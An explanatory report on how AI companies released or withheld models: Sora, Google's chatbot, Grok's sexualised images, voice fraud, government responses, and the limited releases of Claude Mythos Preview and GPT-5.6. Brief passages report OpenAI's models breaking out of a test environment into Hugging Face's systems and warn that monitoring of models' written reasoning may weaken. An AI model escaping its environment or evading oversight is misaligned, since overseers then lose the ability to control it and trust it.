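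OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, with an app where people could scroll through one another's videos. Users who recorded themselves could let friends use their face and voice in videos, and could withdraw permission later. OpenAI's staff publicly disagreed about the launch. John Hallman, a researcher, wrote that he had felt some concern when he learned of it, but thought the team had done as well as it could. Boaz Barak wrote that it was too early for OpenAI to congratulate itself on avoiding deepfakes and the problems of other social media.

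The consent system covered living people who used the app, but OpenAI initially allowed videos of historical figures. Users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King, and in October OpenAI stopped them at his estate's request. Sony AI's researchers had already listed "bringing back the dead" as a common pattern of harm. Copyright holders also complained, according to CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch*, while the app rose to the top of Apple's charts.

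On 24 March 2026 OpenAI said it would close the Sora app, website and developers' version. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a great deal of computing power when every frontier company was short of it. OpenAI told Engadget that the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robots (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) reported that OpenAI would not put video generation into ChatGPT, and connected the decision to the company's plans to sell shares. A licensing agreement to let users make videos of Disney characters collapsed, according to a Hollywood Reporter article cited in VentureBeat's *OpenAI is shutting down Sora, its powerful AI video app*.

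AP (2026) recalled the alarm that Sora had caused in Hollywood and elsewhere, but OpenAI did not give misuse as a reason for closing the product. The prospect of lawsuits and bad publicity may have made an expensive product easier to abandon. On the public record, though, OpenAI closed Sora because of its cost, and concern about misuse had only delayed its release.

### The Google researchers who wanted to release

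The engineers Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, by contrast, objected to Google withholding a chatbot they had built there. Google described the chatbot, Meena, in January 2020 but did not let the public try it, citing safety and bias. Meena became LaMDA, the model behind Google's later demonstrations. In March 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had pressed Google to demonstrate the chatbot publicly and add it to its voice assistant. Executives refused, saying it did not meet the company's safety and fairness standards. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, personally asked them to stay but did not promise a release. They left in late 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT.

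Google kept its chatbot private and lost two of the people who knew most about it. In August 2024 it agreed to pay Character.AI a reported $2.7 billion to license its technology, and hired both men back. Supporters of release can fairly say that Google's caution was expensive and did not keep such chatbots from the public.

Google's managers had some reason to be cautious, however. In October 2024 a mother in Florida sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In November 2025 Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations. The case weakens the claim that Google was protecting people from an imaginary danger, although it concerned emotional dependence and Google had worried mainly about biased and unsafe answers. A longer review of the kind Google was running might not have detected the risk of dependence.

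### Whether withholding reduced harm

For most of the waits, people could find something similar elsewhere.

| Generator | From announcement to general access | Similar tools available during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Imagen | About 20 months | Midjourney, Stable Diffusion |
| DALL-E 2 | Under six months | Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, towards the end |
| Voicebox and VALL-E 2 | Never opened | ElevenLabs and other start-ups |
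| Voice Engine, cloning from a recording | Still closed after 30 months | ElevenLabs and other start-ups |
| Sora | Ten months | Runway, Luma and Kling, from mid-2024 |
| GPT-4o's images | Ten months | Flux, an open-weight model, from August 2024 |

The benefit of withholding Voice Engine depends on how many people who would have misused it give up when the easiest tool is missing, and nobody has measured that directly. If 1,000 people would have used it to deceive somebody and 900 of them bought a rival's service instead, withholding it would have prevented the harm that the other 100 intended.

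The best indirect evidence that a new release can add a great deal of harm, even when similar tools already exist, comes from Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X. In late December 2025, X made it very easy for users to have Grok alter photographs that other people had posted. From a sample of 20,000 images, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. Open-weight models that could make such pictures had been available for three years, but many of these users had evidently not installed one. The estimate would have to be far too high for the change not to have added a great deal of harm.

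Image models with public weights have caused a different kind of harm. In 2025, researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable variants of image generators, each adapted to depict a particular person. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the variants depicted women. Most were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux. Downloading a variant does not prove that someone made an abusive image with it, and the researchers could not see how people used the variants on their own computers. But nobody could have adapted DALL-E 2 this way, because OpenAI kept its weights private.

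The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, confirmed 13 AI-generated videos of abuse in 2024 and 3,440 in 2025. Better search methods may account for part of the rise. The charity has found that offenders adapt freely available models, which they can run at home where no company can monitor them. This supports withholding a model's weights more strongly than withholding a hosted service.

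The data on voice fraud are less informative. Americans told the Federal Trade Commission that they had lost about $2.4 billion to impostors in 2021, $2.6 billion in 2022, $2.7 billion in 2023 and $2.95 billion in 2024. Cheap voice cloning went on sale at the start of 2023. Losses grew by about 4 per cent that year and 9 per cent in 2024, compared with 8 per cent in 2022. Losses should have jumped if cloned voices had transformed this crime, but a few hundred million dollars of new voice fraud could be hidden in these totals. They include email and text scams, the commission does not record whether a voice was synthetic, and many victims never report anything.

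Other numbers sound more alarming but are less reliable. BGR cites reports that voice cloning was the third fastest-growing scam of 2024, but a rare crime can grow quickly and remain rare. In a 2023 survey by the security company McAfee, one in four adults said they had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew somebody who had. McAfee sells protection against scams, and a person who gets a call from a crying "grandson" usually cannot tell a clone from an actor. Individual cases leave less room for doubt. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video meeting in which all the colleagues he saw were deepfakes.

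None of these sources shows what would have happened if OpenAI had sold Voice Engine in 2024. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* argues that researchers should measure the marginal risk of a release, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could do with existing tools. By that standard, the case for withholding looks strongest for a tool that would reach hundreds of millions of people through an app they already use. It is weak for VALL-E 2, a research model whose method was public and whose competitors were on sale.

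### What the delays achieved

Staff who defend the delays can point to safeguards that took time to build, such as OpenAI's filters for DALL-E 2, its consent recordings and its limits on uploaded faces. Each makes the company's own tool harder to abuse. But some safeguards did not last. Within days of Sora 2's launch, websites were offering to remove the watermark from its videos. OpenAI also relaxed its rule on public figures after the longest delay it had imposed on an image generator.

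A second defence is that leading companies set an example. Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI gave similar reasons for withholding voice models in 2023 and 2024. But ElevenLabs, which mattered most because it was selling the service, seems to have responded more to scandal than to their example. It began blocking clones of leading American and British politicians in early 2024, after the fake Biden calls and before OpenAI proposed its no-go list. Protection for ordinary people's voices came more slowly. In March 2025 Consumer Reports tested six cloning services and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of ensuring that the speaker had agreed to be cloned.

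Critics reply that withholding a generator mostly shifts the blame to other companies. If a fraudster uses ElevenLabs instead of an OpenAI tool, the victim loses the same money, but OpenAI stays out of the news. Microsoft could publish a method for copying any voice and still accurately say it had released no tool. But fear of blame also gives a company a reason to add safeguards to what it releases. In January 2026, X restricted Grok's image feature after governments threatened action over the pictures it made.

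## Whether early release helped governments and the public adapt

Governments threatened to act against X within weeks because anyone could see the pictures Grok was making. Staff who favour early release expect societies to adapt to AI in this way, as long as people encounter each new capability while it is still fairly weak.

### OpenAI's case for a gradual introduction

In April 2023 Altman told a journalist that OpenAI could have kept building in private for five more years and produced something "jaw-dropping", but that the public would then have had no chance to prepare (*Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, The Atlantic, 2023). Two months earlier, he had argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand AI, experience its good and bad sides, adapt the economy and pass regulations "while the stakes are relatively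 low". He added that OpenAI would change its plans significantly if the dangers of releasing models began to outweigh the benefits.

OpenAI has repeated the argument ever since. Its 2025 statement on safety described the steady growth of AI's usefulness as an advantage, because each model the world encounters is only slightly better than the last. That December, in *Ten years*, Altman recalled that iterative deployment had been controversial at first and called it "one of our best decisions ever". Altman (2026) wrote in *Our principles* that society has to understand and integrate each new level of capability, and that this "requires time". Two months later, in *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), added the political argument that if many people hold powerful tools, more of them can help build defences, and no small group of companies or governments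 can keep the power to itself.

Wide access also suits OpenAI's business. Its August 2026 newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, described a "flywheel" in which broad access creates scale, scale creates revenue, and revenue pays for the computers that produce more capable models. A launch that gives society time to adapt therefore also helps pay for the next model, to which society will have to adapt again. TechRadar's *'We will learn quickly and course-correct'* found the same tension in Altman's principles, since safety requires restraint while reaching everyone requires speed.

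The argument that early release helps governments and the public adapt has four steps. People see what a model can do, they understand what it means for them, they change a law, habit or tool, and the change is working when the next model arrives. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of succeeding once the previous one had, all four would succeed only 24 per cent of the time. A company can bring about the first step by launching a model, but the others depend on legislators, teachers, employers and users.

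### What counts as adaptation

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and four colleagues, defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. A society can avoid harmful uses, defend against them when they happen, or repair the damage afterwards. With phishing emails, for example, a government could punish senders, a bank could require a second check before large payments, and an insurer could compensate victims.

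Altman and Pachocki define AI resilience similarly, as everything a society could put in place to anticipate, withstand and recover from disruption caused by AI. Their example is the car, which became broadly beneficial only after societies introduced seat belts, driving licences, traffic laws and crash tests. But people died on the roads for decades before most countries required seat belts, so the example also shows how long adaptation can take.

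On either definition, hearing about ChatGPT, using it or worrying about it is not adaptation. Someone who knows that criminals can clone voices has adapted once her family agrees on a password for emergency calls. Readers can therefore check a claim of adaptation if it specifies a change, the date it took effect, and a harm it makes less likely.

### What governments did after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT, with no specific duties for the makers of general-purpose models. National governments began drafting an article on such models in November 2021 and, a week after ChatGPT's launch, agreed a version that left most of the detail for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for much fuller duties, including for the makers of generative AI. The final deal that December had two levels of duties. All providers must document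 their models and respect copyright, and providers of the most powerful models must also test for severe risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. ChatGPT made general-purpose models a central dispute in negotiations that were already under way.

ChatGPT also created opponents of the rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding duties on foundation models with self-regulation, partly to protect young European companies such as Mistral, which was founded in Paris five months after ChatGPT's launch.

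The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch and five days before OpenAI released GPT-5. Companies had two more years to make models released before 2 August comply. The Commission could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026, after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Britain's response is the best evidence that early release helped governments adapt. In March 2023 its government published a plan for AI that relied on existing regulators. In April it promised £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, and in June it announced a summit on AI safety. That November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at the summit in Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. No such plan seems to have existed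 before ChatGPT. GPT-4 and public warnings from researchers and executives also pushed the government to act.

Through AISI, the government had staff who could test later models, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. But AISI depends on companies for access to their models and cannot stop a launch. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading companies had not yet given AISI access to models before release. By the end of that year, AISI had tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their public release.

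Some US government work on AI policy predated ChatGPT. The White House had published a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in October 2022, and Congress had already ordered the government's standards agency to write a framework for managing AI risks. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 went much further, requiring companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. Given its focus on very large models, the order would probably not have been written without ChatGPT and GPT-4.

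President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months later. According to Epoch AI's estimates, the first publicly released model above the threshold was probably xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025. Companies may have reported such models during training, but the reporting requirement had ended before the public could use one. In September 2026, leaders of six AI companies signed an accord with Trump promising internal controls, independent auditors and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils 'always-on' AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Trump has resisted greater government oversight.

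China acted fastest, although OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT there. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, and the final rules took effect on 15 August. The regulator could move quickly because it had already written rules on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media.

| Measure | Time from ChatGPT's launch until it took effect | Effect of the launch | Stronger models already public |
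|---|---|---|---|
| China's rules on generative AI | Over 8 months | Hurried them | GPT-4 |
| US executive order | 11 months, then revoked | Probably caused its rules on large models | GPT-4 |
| Britain's AI Safety Institute | 11 months | Largely caused it, with GPT-4 | GPT-4 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 32 months | Hurried and strengthened them | GPT-4, GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1, o3 |

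None of these measures was ready for GPT-4, which OpenAI launched 15 weeks after ChatGPT, too soon for any government to have passed a new law. But the first three arrived before the reasoning models of late 2024, so they gave governments some time to prepare.

Governments can move much faster when an existing law covers the harm. In February 2024, 18 days after the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire, the US Federal Communications Commission announced that a 1991 law on automated calls also banned AI-generated voices. By contrast, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 created a new duty and gave American platforms a year to set up a way for people to have intimate images, including fakes, removed within 48 hours. Grok's users posted large numbers of such images on X the following winter, months before the deadline.

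### Companies that asked for rules and fought them

Whether a better understanding of AI leads to new rules also depends on what AI companies tell legislators. In June 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of the AI Act while Altman was publicly calling for regulation. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models take precautions against catastrophic harm. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, but the governor vetoed it.

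Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan in 2025 that OpenAI's approach to safety was part of a broader push to minimise government oversight. A company can sincerely want society to adapt and still oppose a badly drafted bill. But if it releases models early to give governments time to regulate, any judgment of how well governments used that time should take the company's lobbying into account.

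OpenAI's position had changed by the autumn of 2026. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four more California bills (Lehane, 2026). He said the company had earlier declined to support some of them but had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities. He warned that time was running out to set safeguards "before AI capabilities outpace the institutions responsible for governing them". ChatGPT's launch, which should have started the preparation, had come nearly four years earlier.

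### What the public learned

The Pew Research Center has asked large samples of American adults about AI repeatedly, which makes its surveys useful for tracking change.

| Date | Adults surveyed | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 10,701 | Had used ChatGPT | 14% |
| July 2023 | 5,057 | Had used ChatGPT | 18% |
| February 2024 | 10,133 | Had used ChatGPT | 23% |
| February to March 2025 | 5,123 | Had used ChatGPT | 34% |
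| December 2022 | 11,004 | More concerned than excited about AI | 38% |
| July to August 2023 | 11,201 | More concerned than excited about AI | 52% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | More concerned than excited about AI | 51% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's launch, then stayed almost level while use nearly doubled. Pew's figure was 37 per cent in 2021, so the rise did not simply continue an earlier trend. ChatGPT may not have caused all of it, because GPT-4, the call for a pause and the executives' warnings came in the same months.

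The surveys support the first step of the argument, that people noticed, but offer less evidence that anyone is safer. In June 2025, 76 per cent of respondents told Pew that it was extremely or very important to be able to tell whether a person or AI had made a picture, video or text. However, 53 per cent had little or no confidence that they could.

The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed people in 17 countries in the autumn of 2022, just before ChatGPT's launch, and again from November 2024 to January 2025 as part of a larger study of 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the original 17 countries, the share willing to rely on AI systems fell from 52 to 43 per cent, and the share worried about AI rose from 49 to 62 per cent. Falling trust may be a healthy reaction to a tool that often makes mistakes, but it did not make people more careful at work. In the larger study, 66 per cent of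 employees who used AI said they had relied on its answers without checking them, and 56 per cent said it had led them to make mistakes.

Lehane has a different worry about public opinion. He told Axios in *Reimagining government + business + AI* (2026) that he feared "the rising risk of unpopular AI" and thought bad politics could crush AI companies if they did not share the wealth they create. A hostile public might demand stricter rules, which would also be a form of adaptation, but not the one OpenAI wants.

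### Schools and employers

Schools had to respond quickly because pupils could use ChatGPT to write essays. New York City's public schools blocked it on their networks in January 2023 and dropped the ban in May, when the chancellor said fear had prompted it. Most schools took much longer to decide how to handle AI. RAND, a research organisation, found that about half of American pupils and teachers were using AI for school in 2025. But only 45 per cent of head teachers said their school or district had a policy or guidance on AI, and more than 80 per cent of pupils said no teacher had shown them how to use it for schoolwork.

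Pupils' use of chatbots has kept growing. Pew reported in February 2026 that 54 per cent of the 1,458 American teenagers it surveyed in autumn 2025 had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. A year earlier, 26 per cent had said they used ChatGPT for it. Because the earlier figure covers only ChatGPT, the rise was probably smaller than it looks.

British universities show more progress. The Higher Education Policy Institute surveyed 1,041 undergraduates in December 2024 and found that 88 per cent had used generative AI in assessed work, up from 53 per cent a year before. The share who thought their teachers were well equipped to work with AI rose from 18 to 42 per cent, still a minority.

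Schools also need experiments to learn which rules work. In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani and her colleagues gave nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school different kinds of help with mathematics. Pupils with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than pupils with only their notes, but 17 per cent worse in a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints, written with teachers, instead of full answers raised practice scores by 127 per cent and largely avoided the exam loss.

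Early release should produce lessons like this, because researchers could run the experiment only once pupils could use such a model. The study appeared as a working paper in July 2024 and in a journal in 2025, when many schools still had no basic policy. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with a study mode and reminders about homework, in August 2026, almost three years after the experiment.

Employers have also adapted unevenly. In the spring of 2025, Gallup found that 40 per cent of American workers used AI at work at least a few times a year, up from 21 per cent two years earlier, but only 30 per cent said their employer had any guidelines or formal policy on it. In a study of 25,000 Danish workers, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found that 83 per cent had used chatbots for work where employers encouraged it, compared with 47 per cent elsewhere.

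Lawyers had an unusually clear warning that chatbots can invent court decisions. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for filing a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. Newspapers around the world reported the case, and several judges began requiring lawyers to disclose or check AI's work. By the end of 2025 a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin listed several hundred cases in which courts had dealt with invented material. Far more people were using chatbots by then, so the rate of such errors may have fallen. Still, some lawyers kept making the mistake despite the publicity and the fine, though they could have avoided it by looking up the cases they cited.

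### How much time society has

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, using it in products, and the slow spread of those products through the economy. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. If AI spreads at a similar speed, a new model will take decades to change hospitals, courts and offices, however well it scores on tests, and institutions will have time to adapt.

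The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* takes nearly the opposite view. The foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, regards speed as the critical difference between AI and earlier technologies. People took millennia to become resilient to fire and will not have that long with AI.

Both can be right, because helpful and harmful uses spread at different speeds. A hospital has to test a tool, train its staff and satisfy its regulator, while a fraudster needs only an account. *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends the "normal technology" view but accepts this difference, noting that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt anything. It concludes that societies should build resilience to misuse. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper,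 likewise expects that damaging AI incidents may become persistent, so that a country's gains from AI will depend partly on how well it limits the harm they cause.

Kapoor prefers this to what he calls extraordinary intervention, such as a government ban on selling a model. Stephen Downes, an education writer who does not fully agree with him, quotes his three reasons. Such interventions restrict people because of harms that others only anticipate, limit the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypass the normal processes of government. Only the first clearly applies when a company withholds its own model, since the company is restricting itself and its customers.

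Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, has made an argument for preparation that doesn't necessarily support release. In an April 2025 essay, she described an "adaptation buffer", the period between a leading company first reaching a capability and that capability becoming cheap enough for almost anyone to have. Training a model to a given level gets cheaper every year, so she argued that trying to keep a capability scarce for ever would fail or require oppressive surveillance. She wants governments and companies to use the buffer to strengthen defences, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

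Releasing a closed model early can leave little time to adapt before open-weight models match it. In hacking skills, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by well under a year, whereas the EU took 32 months to apply its AI rules. Only an organisation that can act in weeks, such as a software company fixing its own code, can do much in that time, and a legislature would have to start before the capability existed.

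Toner's buffer begins when the first company has the capability, whether or not the public can use it. A general release adds to the preparation only if people ignore warnings until they have tried the model themselves. They seem to have done so before ChatGPT. OpenAI warned about GPT-2 in 2019 and sold access to GPT-3 from 2020, but governments reacted little to either. They responded once ChatGPT let millions of people type a question and see the answer, although the model behind it, GPT-3.5, was only a moderate improvement.

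Claude Mythos Preview is evidence against the need for a general release. Anthropic did not let the general public use it, yet TechCrunch judged, according to a summary by Inc. Russia, that its appearance had turned partly theoretical risks into a practical problem. By 2026 officials had used chatbots for years, so they could probably imagine a stronger one from a description. The case for a general release may therefore have been strongest in 2022, when hardly anyone had used a model like ChatGPT.

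### When the next model is different

A quick response to a release may work only for the model that prompted it. In 2023 schools looked for software that could recognise machine-written essays, and OpenAI withdrew its detector after six months because it was too inaccurate. People learned to spot fake pictures by counting fingers, which worked until image generators could draw hands correctly. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but companies have since found ways to get more ability from less computing. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, but only after someone has noticed them.

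The same thing may happen to the companies' own safeguards. Developers watch for misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that models write out as they work. Greg Brockman has warned that this monitoring may become less effective as models do more of their computing without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

The value of early release depends heavily on whether defences against one model also work against the next. Suppose a weak model does 10 units of harm, and its successor would do 100 in an unprepared society. If the weak model prompts a defence that would halve the successor's harm, early release is worthwhile if the chance of having the defence ready in time is above 20 per cent. If the defence fits the old model better and would prevent only a fifth of the successor's harm, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. If a private warning to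 governments would have produced the same defence, early release only adds 10 units of harm.

### Complacency and consent

People who have used several generations of AI without disaster may also stop preparing for one. Altman's remarks show how this can happen. In *Our principles* he called OpenAI's nervousness about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", and in September 2026 he said that AI "has gone better than people thought it was going to go", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren*. Both statements may be true, but the harmlessness of a weak model is little evidence that a strong one will be safe. In the same interview he said that the world was sailing in unknown waters and that caution was warranted.

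Concern about AI has stayed high in Pew's surveys, so they do not suggest a complacent public. Complacency shows up more in how people use the tools. Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 office workers in a 2025 study and found that those with more confidence in AI reported thinking less critically about its work. The finding relies on self-reports, and confident users may have given AI easier tasks. Most contributors to *The Essays*, a 2026 collection by experts from the Imagining the Digital Future Center, similarly feared that people would become passive recipients of machines' advice unless institutions reinvented themselves to protect independent judgment.

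The objection about consent would stand even if adaptation worked well, because the people who had to adapt did not choose the timetable. Teachers, for example, did not ask for ChatGPT in the middle of a school year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not only from laboratories, but OpenAI still decides when to release each model.

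OpenAI's leaders reply that withholding a model is also a choice made for the public without its consent. Lehane (2025), in *To get AI right, it should be a right*, argued for treating access to AI as a right. According to the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN, Altman told Politico in October 2026 that he would not limit access even if doing so guaranteed there would be no large-scale hacks, misuse or fraud, because he expects AI to do far more good than harm. He called catastrophic risks unacceptable, but also rejected a world in which one laboratory decides who may use the strongest models. His position is reasonable when judged by total benefits and harms, but it doesn't answer people who are defrauded with AI tools they never used.

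Existing democratic institutions have no regular way to approve a launch, and a vote on every model would be impractical, but these institutions can set conditions for launches in advance. In a Pew survey in August 2024, 58 per cent of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. Since then, companies have mostly released models in the United States under rules they wrote themselves.

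### OpenAI's revised argument

In 2023 Altman criticised the open letter proposing a six-month pause. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, he said on the podcast *Invest Like the Best* that development might have to slow down so that society could prepare, Inc. Russia reported. By then 1,178 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an appeal for the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development if necessary.

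Altman told Axios in September that he expected progress on alignment and safety to set the pace from then on. In November he said that it "would be very bad" if the world and the companies treated the next four years like the last four, according to Business Today. On ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI published a longer version of the new position. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the position is that developers should have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability threshold, under standards that all the leading companies share.

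In the 2023 argument, a launch prompts society to build safeguards. Under the 2026 proposal, developers need some of those safeguards in place before they build the model. OpenAI has not dropped the older argument, and the two are compatible if society can adapt to ordinary harms after a launch but needs protection from catastrophic ones beforehand. Before the public has used a new model, however, someone still has to decide which kind of harm it is likely to cause.

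## Release to selected organisations only: Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra

A company that expects a model to help both defenders and criminals can release it only to a few chosen organisations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and OpenAI did it with the hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra that September. Both companies hoped that defenders would fix their software before attackers had an equally good tool.

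### Why the company checks the customer

Companies usually control a dangerous ability by training the model to refuse certain requests. This works badly in computer security because attackers and defenders ask for the same things. The maintainer of a web browser may ask a model to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove that the flaw is serious, and a thief would make the same request. In a limited release, the company considers who is asking as well as what they ask. It has to decide whom to admit, what proof to require, which functions everyone else may use, and what must change before it admits more people.

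How much a head start helps defenders depends on how quickly they can fix flaws. Suppose a model finds 3,000 serious flaws and the people who maintain the software can fix 150 a week. After nine weeks they have fixed 1,350, and attackers who then get a similar model can search for the other 1,650. More programmers would help these maintainers, but finding flaws faster would not. Users also have to install each fix, and many do so late.

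Admitting more partners speeds up repairs but makes access harder to police. If each partner independently has a 1 per cent chance of letting an outsider in during a given month, the chance that at least one does so that month is about 40 per cent with 50 partners and 87 per cent with 200. The company can close the account once it notices, but the outsider keeps any exploits the model has already written.

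### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 along with Project Glasswing, its programme for sharing the model with defenders. Anthropic (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic also offered access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

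Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. In a few weeks of tests, Anthropic's staff used it to find thousands of serious zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、同社史上最高性能のAI「Mythos」発表 危険性を踏まえ一般公開見送り* (2026) gives two examples, a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Such flaws had survived human review and, in some cases, millions of automated tests. Engineers with no security training also used the model to produce working exploits that let them run commands on someone else's computer.

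Those counts measure what the model could find and don't show how much partners repaired. Anthropic said it had not trained the model specially for hacking, and that the ability came from the model's general skill at programming and reasoning. The ability would therefore probably have been hard to remove without making the model worse at programming.

Anthropic offered partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, according to Quartz (2026), and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, so the credits would buy up to 800 billion output tokens. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because it was giving away its own product. Partners could also use the model to write repairs, but people still have to check them, and volunteer projects could use only the donation, not the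 credits, to pay people.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer, accepted Anthropic's reasoning. He wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* (2026) that restricting the model to security researchers "sounds necessary to me".

On 2 June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from more than 15 countries, including power, water and telecoms companies and healthcare providers. It chose organisations where a successful attack on their code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. They also had to meet its security requirements, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic said it would not make such a model widely available until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse.

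A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. Glasswing partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient. The company had kept to its stated condition, but it alone judged whether its safeguards were robust enough.

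The partners' lead over the public was shorter than the nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, because OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which made a similar leap in cyber ability, to the public in April. GPT-5.5 had safeguards, so criminals who wanted a model without any still had to wait for open-weight developers to catch up. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag applied to Mythos Preview, criminals would have had an equivalent between early August and early November.

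Some outsiders may have reached Mythos without permission. The blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) says that a group on the chat service Discord did so by guessing the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits and using a contractor's access. It concludes that a forbidden model is "mostly forbidden to people who ask".

Partners could also lose access without doing anything wrong. According to notices on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5 became unavailable at some point after its launch. Anthropic restored access for a set of American organisations after the US government approved it and lifted export controls. A hospital or water company that had built its security checks around the model would have had to manage without it in the meantime. By version 5.2, Anthropic was offering Mythos to vetted life scientists as well as cyber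 defenders.

### GPT-5.6 and the government's request

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the launch of GPT-5.6, a family of three models. OpenAI had shown officials its plans and wanted to release the models to the public within weeks. The Information reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Sam Altman told staff on 24 June that the company would begin with a small group of partners at the government's request. In a memo the next day, he wrote that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". He hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

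OpenAI began the preview on 26 June and argued for wider access in its launch document, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). The company wrote that the models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. Sol, the strongest model, could not carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target by itself. By this reasoning, a delay denies help to defenders outside the chosen group and gives them little protection. OpenAI warned that this opportunity for defenders could shrink as models got better at attacking.

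This argument does not apply to Mythos Preview, which was also very good at exploiting flaws. Whether a limited release helps defenders therefore depends partly on whether the model is better at repairing flaws or exploiting them, which testers can measure. The government has not published its reasons for treating GPT-5.6 as it did, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials disputed OpenAI's tests or wanted more time.

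OpenAI agreed partly out of self-interest. According to one of The Information's sources, Altman told staff that going along with the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. By 1 September, Sol was OpenAI's most advanced public model.

### GPT-6 Astra

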